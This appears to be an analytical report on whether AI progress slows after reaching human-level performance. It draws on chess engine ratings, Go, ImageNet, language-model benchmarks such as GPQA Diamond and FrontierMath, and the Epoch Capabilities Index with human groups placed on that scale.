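According to *the new chess world champion* (2014), people once thought that doubling a chess computer's speed added 50 Elo points, and ten years later the estimate was closer to 30. These are diminishing returns from computing power, and the estimates don't refer to how well people play.

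### Why the ratings bunched together after 2020

From the last row of the table, it looks as though progress stopped. The association did report its first rating above 3600 in May 2023, for a program at 3610 (SSDF 2023), but that rating was based on only 297 games, and the year-end leader was rated 3586.

Most of this is probably because draws compress rating differences. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine that has led the field for years, give an example in their online guide. A match that ends with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is a convincing victory, yet the winner scores only 58.5%, a lead of about 60 Elo points. Without the draws, the lead would be about 390. Strong engines now draw nearly every game that starts from a balanced position.

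The size of the rating gap between two chess engines depends on which openings the testers use. In *Useful data*, a collection of Stockfish test results, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 72 rating points from balanced openings and by 164 from openings that favour one side. The newer engine is clearly much better. In games of about a minute each, Stockfish 14 would have needed roughly 16 times as much thinking time to match it.

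Measured progress also depends on how ratings are calculated. In the discussion of Schröder's *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021* (2021), Larry Kaufman, a developer of the Komodo engine, warned that one popular method shrinks gains as draws become more common, possibly by half, so that progress would seem to be "faltering". He also found a bias that exaggerates gains. When he tested programs against Lc0, an engine of a different design, rating differences were about a third smaller than on the usual lists. But his programs ranged from about 2000 points to the strongest of the day, so that correction applies both below and above the human level and has little effect on the comparison between them.

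Pohl (2026) still tests Stockfish from openings that favour one side. He rates Stockfish 16 (June 2023) at 3811, Stockfish 17 (September 2024) at 3846 and Stockfish 19 (September 2026) at 3905. The rating rose by 29 points a year over the first interval and 30 over the second, with no sign of slowing. A development version from late November 2026 is rated 3920.

Those 30 points are not comparable with the Swedish list's 48 because the two lists use different scales. Scales differ even between lists kept by the same group. In Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Stockfish 18 has 4093 points in one chess variant and 3829 in another. Pohl calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks they no longer correspond to human ratings. The Stockfish developers consider it almost impossible to place their engine on the human scale, since a person would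 have to play it until they had won or drawn at least a handful of games.

Draws may also limit ratings, even though the Elo formula sets no maximum. *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), a set of seminar notes from the University at Buffalo, suggests that the best engines may already be able to score at least 25% against any possible opponent. If so, the formula implies that even a perfect player would be no more than about 200 points above them, and the notes put perfect play somewhere between 3500 and 4000. The 25% is a guess, and similar guesses have been wrong before. In the 1990s some people said that every game would be a draw once engines could look 14 moves ahead (counting each side's moves separately). *time odds matches*, a page on an engine developer's website, describes how that turned out to be wrong.

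Chess probably does have a ceiling, then, but this one would be 600 to 1,100 points above the best rating any person has held.

### How engines kept improving without better teachers

Ng's argument that people become less useful once a system outperforms them gives no firm basis for predicting whether progress in chess will slow at the human level. The rules determine who won, so no human has to judge the results, and developers can test any change to a chess program by having it play thousands of games.

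Older engines did get a good deal of their knowledge from people, though, as hand-written rules for judging a position. *Useful data* includes results from a tournament of very fast games among Stockfish versions 7 to 15. Versions 8 to 11 gained 96, 47, 57 and 32 points over their predecessors. Version 12, released in 2020, added a small neural network to judge positions and gained 174 points. The next three versions gained between 71 and 77 points each.

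Stockfish's shrinking gains before version 12 look like what Ng describes, with human knowledge gradually running out. But this happened at a rating above 3500 on the Swedish list, so hand-written knowledge had kept helping for hundreds of points past the best human players. Replacing the human source of knowledge then restored the pace. Stockfish 19 learned from hundreds of billions of positions scored by another engine's network, a source of improvement that Ng's three kinds of human help don't include.

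Testing an engine against its own earlier versions tends to exaggerate its progress. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* puts the gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 at 631 points in direct games and 379 on a rating list with many different engines. It also estimates that faster computers explain 30% to 50% of the improvement over the eight years between the two versions.

### Go and poker

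There is much less data for Go, because early programs rarely entered tournaments. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) dates the first program to 1968 and thinks programs were better than human beginners by 1987. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017, so programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range.

In October 2017 DeepMind announced a version of AlphaGo that had learned only by playing against itself. It beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, a lead of about 360 points by the Elo formula. If games between versions of the same program exaggerate the difference in strength as much in Go as they did for Stockfish, the real lead would be nearer 220 points. Either figure is a very large gain for the five months after AlphaGo passed the human level.

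This is a single step, which is too little to show a trend, and part of the rise before it came from spending on hardware. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that programs at an event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips for a match in October 2015. Go is evidence that programs did not stop improving at the human level, but it is much weaker evidence about how fast they improved before and after reaching it.

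*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent review of several fields, covers programs for limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. In 2007 researchers at the University of Alberta built Polaris, which narrowly lost to two professionals and then beat a team of six. In 2015 they produced Cepheus, which plays so close to perfectly that nobody can expect to beat it. Progress ended at that limit because hardly any improvement was possible, years after professionals had begun losing to programs.

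### ImageNet errors on a logarithmic scale

People wrote ImageNet's labels, so Ng's argument should apply to it better than to any game. In the usual contest, a system had five guesses per photograph and was right if any of them matched the label. The human scores on this task are rough. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) tested five untrained people, who got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The trained baseline is the 5.1% error rate of the better of two annotators who had studied the categories.

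AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012, was the first entrant to beat the untrained people. Microsoft's systems passed the trained annotator in 2015. The first, in February, had an error rate of 4.94%, too close to the annotator's 5.1% to show which was better, because the annotator labelled only 1,500 images and chance alone could move that score by about a point. By December the best error rate was 3.6%, clearly below the annotator's.

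On the raw scale, progress seems to fade at just this point. The best accuracy rose 9.7 percentage points from 2012 to 2014 and only 3.4 points from 2014 to 2016. The negative logarithm of the error rate is a better measure, because it goes up by the same amount (0.69) every time the errors halve:

| Year | Best error rate | Accuracy | Negative log of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 71.8% | 1.27 |
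| 2012 | 16.4% | 83.6% | 1.81 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 2.70 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 3.32 |
| 2016 | 3.3% | 96.7% | 3.41 |

The last column rises by 0.36 a year from 2010 to 2014, before systems passed the human score, and by 0.35 a year from 2014 to 2016. The line is roughly straight, with no visible bend as it passes the human score. In 2017 a system reached about half the human error rate, which adds roughly another 0.26.

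Five points are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the answer depends on where the "before" period starts. If it starts in 2012, when deep learning arrived with AlexNet, the pace was 0.45 a year before systems passed the human level and about a fifth lower afterward.

Faulty labels have the opposite effect. The researchers who reported the 3.3% error rate sorted their model's mistakes by cause, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts only 43% of them as truly the model's fault. The others came from wrong labels, near-synonyms or photographs whose official subject was hard to notice. If no system since 2010 could have avoided about 1.9 points of the error, removing them would give a pace of 0.42 a year before 2014 and 0.61 after. That would turn a slight slowdown into a marked acceleration, which is a good reason not to rely on either finding.

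AI Impacts reports that scores kept rising until 2020, but more slowly than before. The slower rise could be the gradual slowdown Ng expects or an effect of the label errors, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

ImageNet does not refute Ng either, because no one knows how well the best people could do. People don't seriously practise sorting photographs into a thousand categories. The trained annotator's mistakes typically came from confusing similar things, such as breeds of dog, or forgetting that a category existed. A team of specialists with a list of the categories would surely have made fewer mistakes, and Ng's argument depends on their level. The systems' mistakes tended to involve context, where people could still see what had gone wrong and correct it. So human help could probably still have brought the error rate well below 5.1%.

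### What carries over, and a human line that moved

Chess and Go are a poor test of the claim that systems trained on human writing will level off near the writers' ability. Deep Blue won at chess by searching some 200 million positions a second, a method people could not copy. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from only the rules and games against itself. Neither system learned by imitating people, and both worked in a closed setting where the rules settle the result. Their record is good evidence against a general barrier at the human level, but no comparable rules settle whether a language model's legal advice is right.

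The programs were also narrow. A chess engine that gains a hundred rating points does not get better at anything else, so a long run of progress in one game is weak evidence about whether a broad range of skills would keep improving together.

The human level in chess also rose, partly because of computers. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, analysed 11.6 million moves by elite players and found that their decisions had improved fairly steadily for four decades. Only the youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when strong programs and the internet became widely available. The neural-network engines of the late 2010s have so far had no significant effect on the best players. The record for the youngest player to become a grandmaster, the highest title in chess, fell from 15 years and 6 months in 1958 to 12 years and 4 months.

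Rating inflation is unlikely to explain the higher human ratings, at least up to 2011. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) compared ratings with the quality of the moves and found little or no inflation. But the best human rating rose only 31 points between 2006 and 2020, from 2851 to 2882, while the top program rating on the Swedish list rose 671.

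## Language-model benchmarks that have expert scores

Language-model benchmarks are a better test than chess of the argument that AI levels off near the ability of the people it imitates. To test this, a benchmark needs a human score, dated model scores above and below that score, and enough room above it for further progress to show. Only a few benchmarks come close to meeting these requirements.

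| Benchmark | Human score, and who set it | Crossing | Before | At the crossing | After | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 69.7%, PhD-level experts hired by OpenAI | Sept 2024 | 39% (late 2023) | 77.3% | 88.1% (July 2025) | 95.5% (Sept 2026) |
| GPQA Diamond | 81.2%, experts in the original study | Dec 2024 | 39% (late 2023) | 87.7% | 91.7% (Nov 2025) | 95.5% (Sept 2026) |
| FrontierMath | 35%, problems solved by at least one of eight teams | during 2025 | 2%, or 24% with o3 (Dec 2024) | 40.7% (Dec 2025) | 94% (Sept 2026) | 94% (Sept 2026) |
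| MATH | 90%, one three-time Olympiad gold medallist | Sept 2024 | 60.3% (May 2024) | 94.8% | – | 94.8% (Sept 2024) |
| MMLU | 89.8%, an estimate for experts | Sept 2024, in OpenAI's series | about 85% (2023) | 92.3% | – | 92.3% (Sept 2024) |
| OSWorld | 72.4%, computer-science students | Dec 2025 | 24.5% (Dec 2024) | 72.6% | 75.0% (2026) | 75.0% (2026) |

The human scores for GPQA Diamond, MATH and OSWorld come from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection. The model scores come from several testers, sometimes within one row, but this probably makes little difference. Epoch AI compared eight developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with its independent runs and found no significant difference for any of them, although its runs have a standard error of two to three points.

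### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. It includes only questions that the experts who checked them answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts did. The non-experts had, or were studying for, doctorates in other fields. They scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the selection rule excluded the questions they tended to get right.

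The same rule probably inflates the experts' 81.2%. When OpenAI hired PhD-level experts to take the finished test, they scored 69.7%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts scored 65% on the full GPQA set, from which the Diamond questions come, or 74% excluding mistakes they recognised themselves. The 69.7% therefore looks like a better human baseline than the 81.2%, though both are worth testing.

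A sharp slowdown at either baseline would be hard to attribute to the percentage scale, because neither baseline is high enough for the scale to cause much flattening. After correcting for guessing, 69.7% becomes about 60%, where a score should climb at 96% of its peak speed. The 81.2% becomes 75%, where a score should climb at 75% of its peak speed.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1, a reasoning model announced that September, scored 77.3%, passing the lower baseline. GPT-4o, released in May, scored 50.6%. OpenAI called o1 the first model to beat the experts it had hired on this benchmark, but added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects.

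For the slopes on either side of the human score, it is safer to use one tester throughout. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) gives scores for more than a hundred models, all run with the same prompts. These four were the best on its list when they came out:

| Model | Date | Score | Corrected for guessing | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% | 33.7% | −0.68 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1% | 78.8% | 1.31 |
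| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% | 88.9% | 2.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 95.5% | 93.9% | 2.74 |

In this series o3 was the first model above 81.2%. The yearly gain in log-odds before and after it was

$$\text{before: } \frac{1.31-(-0.68)}{11/12} \approx 2.2 \qquad\qquad \text{after: } \frac{2.74-1.31}{10/12} \approx 1.7$$

That is a fall of about a fifth, similar to the one in chess. But it is based on three scores, the last of which depends on about nine wrong answers. Given ordinary sampling error, the later rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.7.

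The calculation also assumes that a perfect system would score 100%. If six of the 198 questions were faulty, the ceiling would be 97%, and the rates before and after the crossing would be 2.3 and 2.8, so progress would have sped up. Margondai and colleagues cite an audit that found the large majority of the questions valid, which is compatible with a ceiling of either 97% or 100%.

Using the companies' announcements gives a less favorable picture of progress. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it, with a score of 87.7%. The best model had scored 39% about 13 months earlier. The log-odds rose by 3.1 over those 13 months, or 2.9 a year. They rose by only 1.1 over the next 14 months, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, or slightly less than 1 a year. Measured this way, progress slowed by two-thirds after models passed the experts. Assuming a ceiling of 97%, it still slowed by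 nearly half.

The two series disagree mainly because of o3, which scored 3.6 points lower in Vals AI's test of the released version than in the earlier announcement. The early version may have used more computation per question. In both series, the pace before the crossing is unusually high because the first reasoning models arrived then. The log-odds rose by about 1.5 in the four months from GPT-4o to o1. Some slowing after such a fast rise would be unsurprising wherever the human score was.

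No model on Vals AI's list has beaten Gemini 3.1 Pro since February 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol came closest with 95.2%, one correct answer behind out of 396, counting each model's answers under two prompting methods. Several newer models scored 93% to 94%, and Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new releases. This final plateau is 14 points above the higher expert score and 26 above the lower one, so it has little to do with either and is what one would expect near the benchmark's ceiling.

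### FrontierMath

Human scores on FrontierMath are much lower, so the 100% ceiling should not slow progress when models reach them. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which about forty people, a mix of exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject specialists, worked in eight teams on 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22% on the same problems, solving only ones that at least one team had also solved.

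It is hard to say which figure is the human level. No team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, so the 19% is probably too low for a well-chosen team. The 35% reflects up to eight human attempts at each problem, while the model had one. Research-level problems also made up 70% of the competition, compared with 40% of the full benchmark. Reweighting the results to match the benchmark raises the two figures to about 30% and 52%.

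Epoch AI is right to doubt its own adjustment. The same reweighting gives o4-mini 37%, but it scored 19% when Epoch AI ran it on the whole benchmark. If the adjustment inflates the teams' scores in the same proportion, the human range falls to 15–27%. But the teams had only four and a half hours, and survey respondents reported spending about 40 minutes on just their favourite problem. Given days and the right specialist for each problem, people would score far higher than any of these figures.

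Models passed all of them within two years. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the highest model score was 2.0% in late 2024, 24% after OpenAI announced o3, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that it had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had predicted 32% for the end of 2026.

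The problems ask for an exact answer, so a lucky guess is rare and no correction for guessing is needed. Taking the 35% as the human baseline and December 2025 as the first date clearly past it, the log-odds are:

- December 2024, with o3: ln(0.24 / 0.76) = −1.15
- December 2025: ln(0.407 / 0.593) = −0.38
- September 2026: ln(0.94 / 0.06) = 2.75

The gain was 0.8 in the year before and 3.1 in the nine months after, which is about 4.2 a year. Starting from the 2.0% that preceded o3 raises the earlier gain to 3.5, still below the later rate.

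Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a revision on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The September 2026 score comes after the revision and the earlier scores come before it, so part of the increase may be due to the changes in the test.

This effect has a limit. If every faulty problem had been impossible, the old ceiling would have been 58%, so the 40.7% would become 70% and the 24% would become 41%. The log-odds would then rise by 1.2 in the year before and at a rate of 2.5 a year afterwards, so the rate of progress would still double. Progress would slow, from 4.2 a year to 2.5, only if this worst case were combined with the 2.0% starting point. Some of the faulty problems were surely still solvable.

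OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so there is reason for some caution about the scores of its models in particular. Still, the top AI score was within the range of estimates of human performance at the end of 2025, and nine months later it was 42 points above the highest estimate. Three or four data points are too few to measure the rate of progress well, but they are enough to rule out a stall at any of these human scores.

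### Two series that stop at the human score

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the highest human score is 90%, achieved by a single Olympiad gold medallist. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o scored 60.3%, o1-preview 85.5% and o1 94.8%. The frontier score rose from 30 points below the gold medallist's score to about 5 points above it in four months.

The comparison is loose because the Policy Lab lists the gold medallist's score under level 5, the hardest problems, while OpenAI's scores are for the whole benchmark. If the medallist did face only level 5 problems, the equivalent score on the whole benchmark would be higher than 90%, and o1 may not have passed it.

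The MATH curve shows no slowing on the way to the human score. There is no data after that point because developers lost interest in the benchmark. OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that recent models did so well on MATH that the benchmark no longer distinguished between them.

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, and GPT-4 scored roughly 85%. OpenAI later reported 88.0% for GPT-4o and 92.3% for o1-preview, which passed the expert estimate of 89.8%.

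This curve did flatten, but below the expert estimate, which doesn't fit a barrier at human performance. The slow stretch that Marcus noticed, from GPT-4 to its successors, was at 85% to 88%. The log-odds of the score rose less in the fourteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o than in the four months from GPT-4o to o1-preview, when the score passed the expert estimate. This comparison holds for any assumed maximum score between 93.5% and 100%.

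The lower of those two ceilings is more realistic. Margondai and colleagues cite a finding that 6.5% of MMLU's questions have errors in the answer key, which would put the ceiling at about 93.5%. This estimate comes from the questions, independently of Krakauer's fitted curve, and it is very close to the 94% at which that curve levels off. A score of 92.3% would leave about one point to gain. Differences between scores at that height already look like noise. The full o1 scored 90.8%, less than its preview version, although it did better on MATH and GPQA.

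GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo differ by about 1 point on MMLU and 9 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options per question, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). So part of the 2024 plateau on MMLU came from the test. Scores on MMLU-Pro later flattened too, although it has no comparable expert score. In early 2026 its fifteen best models all scored between 87% and 91.2%, and o1, by then more than a year old, was third with 89.3%.

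### Working on a computer

OSWorld has 361 tasks on a working computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. A system passes a task if it leaves the files or settings in the right state. The human score, 72.4%, comes from computer-science students who did not know the software. Because that score is well below 100%, a slowdown at the human level would be easy to see.

Models approached the human score with almost no slowing. The best score was 24.5% at the end of 2024. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4% in late September 2025, and by the end of the year the best score was 72.6%. In log-odds, the score rose by 1.59 over the first nine months and 0.51 over the next three, which are annual rates of 2.1 and 2.0.

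Whether models had passed the students by then depends on how passing is defined, because the margin was 0.2 points and sampling error on 361 tasks is nearly five points either way. Stanford HAI gives a 2025 figure of 66.3% and describes models as still six points short. Epoch AI initially gave the same figure but later revised it.

The evidence after that is poor. Arahi AI, a company that sells AI agents, writes that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reportedly scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark. Three more months at the 2025 pace would have taken the score to about 82%, so the lower figure could indicate a slowdown at the human level. But it is second-hand, and the gain over 72.6% is smaller than the sampling error. It also may not have been the highest score for long.

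RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, shows a similar pattern. METR, the AI evaluation organisation that made it, scaled the scores so that the starting code gets 0 and the human experts' result is 1. The frontier score rose from 0.61 at the end of 2024 to 1.13 a year later, although the second figure covers only five of the seven problems. Epoch AI calculates a theoretical maximum of about 1.8, well above the experts' result, but there is no dated score from later in 2026 to show what happened next.

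On RE-Bench, the date when AI overtakes experts depends on how long the experts had to work. Margondai and colleagues report that the best AI agents scored about four times as high as experts when both had two hours, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

### Benchmarks that are easy for people

Another group of benchmarks tests what almost everyone can do. In HellaSwag, the task is to pick the sensible continuation of a short description, and in WinoGrande, it is to identify which of two nouns a sentence refers to. People scored 95.6% on HellaSwag and 94% on WinoGrande. Both scores come from majority votes among crowd workers, a method that pushes human scores closer to 100%. On VPCT, a test of simple physical reasoning from pictures, three volunteers scored 100%, so no model can score higher.

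When the human score on a test is close to the highest achievable score, it is hard to tell whether models have stopped improving at the human level or are just running out of points to gain. Suppose that 2% of HellaSwag's questions are faulty, so the highest achievable score is 98%, and that a model has just matched the human score of 95.6%. If its ability grows by one log-odds unit over the next year, its score rises to 97.1%, compared with 95.6% if its ability stops growing. That 1.5-point difference is close to the sampling error of each score, which is about 1.3 points either way on a test of 1,000 questions. On OSWorld, the same one-unit gain starting from 72.6% would add 15 points.

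Stanford HAI's chart, like Kiela's, doesn't show these maximum scores. It plots each frontier score as a percentage of the human score, so a perfect score is 105% for HellaSwag and 138% for OSWorld.

Stanford HAI's invalid-question rate of 42% for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is probably a poor basis for estimating the benchmark's ceiling. People with at least a bachelor's degree scored 96.8%, which they could hardly have done if 42% of the questions were faulty. The chart behind the figure is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. That would be 21 questions, far too few to explain a plateau at the human score.

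SimpleBench is the most promising of the easy benchmarks for testing whether progress slows at human level. It consists of common-sense trick questions, on which nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. That is an average of individuals, so the ceiling is probably 10 to 15 points higher. In May 2026 Epoch AI wrote that models had climbed close to the human average over the previous year and a half, which is too recent to show whether they will stall there. If the frontier score stayed near 84% for a year or two while the same models kept improving on other benchmarks, that would be evidence of a barrier, at least for this sort of question.

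Models have not yet reached human performance on some tests that people find easy, so their progress at that level can't be examined yet. On ClockBench, which asks for the time on an analogue clock, people scored 90.1% and the best model scored 50.1%, according to the AI Index.

### Which curves bear on the question

FrontierMath is the clearest case of progress continuing past human scores without slowing, though its questions changed along the way. Scores on GPQA Diamond also rose far above the experts' and flattened only at around 95%. Between those points, progress may have slowed by a fifth or by much more, depending on which version of o3 is counted, so GPQA Diamond is weaker evidence than its final score suggests. Progress on MMLU slowed for a time before scores reached the expert estimate, and scores later flattened near the ceiling set by errors in its answer key. MATH, OSWorld and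 RE-Bench have too little data from after models passed the human scores to show whether progress slowed, and most of the easy benchmarks could not show this with any amount of data.

The table includes a benchmark only if models caught up with its human score, so it leaves out any benchmark on which progress stalled well short of people. It therefore can't show how often models reach the human score, but this selection doesn't bias the comparison of how fast they improved before and after reaching it.

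AI progress in one forecasting contest does seem to have levelled off near the human level. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has professional forecasters and AI systems predict the same future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a head-to-head score on which 0 is a tie and a negative number means that the professionals won. The AI team's score was −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and had fallen to −20.0 by the second quarter of 2025. It then rose almost 19 points, to −1.25 in spring 2026, but only about one more point, to −0.26, that summer.

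Two seasons are not enough to establish a plateau. The 1-point gain from spring to summer could easily be due to chance, and so could the professionals' remaining lead. The questions also change each season, so the series is noisier than a fixed benchmark. Individual professionals took the top four places in the summer ranking. But they held only six of the top ten, down from nine in spring, so AI systems were still moving up near the top of the ranking.

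Forecasting also has a Bayes error, a minimum error that remains because nobody can know in advance how an uncertain event will turn out. If the ten professionals are already close to it, the AI team has little room to improve and would end up tied with them. A real limit on AI skill would look the same for now. If a stronger group of human forecasters clearly beat both teams on the same questions, that would count against the first explanation, because it would show that there was still room to improve.

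## Many benchmarks on one scale, with human groups placed on it

Most single benchmarks have only a few scores on either side of the human baseline, which makes a slowdown there hard to measure. Combining many benchmarks gives a longer record, because harder tests can still measure progress after easier ones saturate. Ho and colleagues put 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale, using an S-shaped formula that relates a score to ability. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab then placed groups of people on the scale.

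### How 38 benchmarks become one scale

The data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Only about a fifth of the cells have a score (1,324 out of 6,802), since nobody tests every model on every benchmark. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, under consistent conditions. It collected results for the other 33 from outside sources, whose test conditions vary. The researchers dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models would do little to link one benchmark to another.

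Suppose model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1, meaning that one unit of ability adds one unit of log-odds. The two scores are 2 and −1 in log-odds, so the hard benchmark is 3 units more difficult. Model B took only the hard benchmark and scored 73%, or +1 in log-odds, so it is 2 units more able than model A. The formula predicts a score of 98% for model B on the easy benchmark.

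With real data the links conflict, so the researchers look for the values that fit best overall. They choose an ability *C* for each model *m*, and a difficulty *D* and slope α for each benchmark *b*, to make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{(m,b)} \left[\,\text{score}_{m,b} - \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)\right]^2$$

The sum covers the 1,324 known scores, and a small penalty discourages extreme values. Because errors are measured in percentage points and the S-curve is nearly flat at the top, a benchmark that a model has nearly solved hardly affects its estimated ability. If two benchmarks have equal slopes, one on which the model scores 98% has less than a hundredth of the influence of one on which it scores 50%.

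Many sets of values fit equally well, because doubling every slope while halving every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty. The researchers therefore give WinoGrande, the test of which noun a sentence refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The size of a unit is arbitrary, but a bend would appear whichever benchmark they had chosen.

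The fit does not use release dates. When Ho and colleagues plotted the abilities of record-setting models against those dates, they found a roughly straight line rising by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). The yearly rise is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5 (2.65).

The straight line also reflects growing budgets. The researchers estimate that if training computation stayed fixed, better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year, though the figure could be from 0.1 to 0.5. If developers stopped increasing their spending, progress could slow by nearly half, whatever level AI had reached.

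Epoch AI keeps an updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models are 0.84 units apart in the original paper, so one unit is about 24 index points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

### Human groups as extra rows in the table

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab treated each human group as if it were another model. It entered the group's published benchmark scores in a new row and let the same fitting procedure estimate an ability:

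| Group | Ability | Scores behind the estimate | When models pass it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 | 34.5% on MMLU, 88.4% on ScienceQA (science questions) | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalists, educated in another field | 1.54 | 21.9% on GPQA Diamond, 96.8% on GSM8K, 40% on the hardest MATH problems, 72.4% on OSWorld | February 2024 |
| Domain experts | 2.54 | 69.7% and 81.2% on GPQA Diamond, 89.8% on MMLU | May 2025 |
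| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 35% on FrontierMath, 79.6% on PRBench Finance | no date given |
| Top performers | 4.53 | 90% on the hardest MATH problems, 90% on GeoBench (a geography test) | October 2027 (forecast) |

These abilities are not directly comparable with those in the original paper, because the Policy Lab removed eight benchmarks, including WinoGrande, and had to fix the scale with ScienceQA instead. GPT-5's ability is 2.81 on the new scale and 2.65 on the old one.

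The dates at which models reach each human group's ability cannot show whether progress was steady, because the Policy Lab read them off a straight line fitted to the three best models available at each date. The line rises 0.99 units in the 14 months from average people to generalists, 1.00 units in the 15 months from generalists to experts, and 1.99 units in the 29 months from experts to top performers. The rate is about 0.8 units a year each time because the line is straight. If progress had paused for four months at the expert level, the dates would still imply a constant rate, and the pause could show up only in the models' distances from the line.

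### The change of pace in 2024

Progress may also not follow a single straight line. Ho and colleagues found that it sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI repeated the analysis on the index, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a record. It tried 5,000 possible break dates and chose 8 April 2024, which left the smallest errors. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it.

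Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also compared them on two standard measures that penalise the extra flexibility, and two lines scored better on both. When the researchers resampled the data, the two-line model did better in 80% to 90% of cases. The date of the break is much less certain than the speed-up, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024, and the faster rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the slower one. Ho and colleagues' procedure also found many false breaks in artificial data. Still, the estimate that the rate nearly doubled makes a slowdown unlikely in this period, when models passed the level of skilled generalists.

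*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison, tested eight curves on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time), a combined mathematics score, and the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. The curves were a straight line, a line with a possible break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen over time. The researchers fitted each curve to the early models, predicted the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process.

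On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and also improved faster. Several of the steepening curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

Progress on WeirdML followed one straight line, neither speeding up nor slowing down. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. There was also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

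### Distances from the line near the expert level

Epoch AI updated the two trend lines in September 2026. The index had risen 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for the earlier kind. The data include the fitted line and every record score, so readers can check whether scores fell below the line as models passed human experts.

The human groups can be placed on the index using models that appear on both scales. The Policy Lab puts Claude 3 Opus just above 1.54 and GPT-5 at 2.81, and these models score 126.5 and 150 on the index. One Policy Lab unit therefore equals nearly 19 index points, which puts domain experts at about 145, the expert committee at about 153 and top performers at about 182. The Policy Lab ranks Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro level with domain experts, and the model's first version scores 144.6 on the index, close to the converted value. The conversion is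 less reliable at lower levels. It would put average people at about 108, a score Google's GLaM had already reached in December 2021, a year before the Policy Lab's date for AI matching average people.

The table lists every record-setting reasoning model up to June 2026, with its distance above or below Epoch AI's line on the day it came out:

| Model | Released | Index | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|
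| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | −0.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | −0.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | −0.9 |
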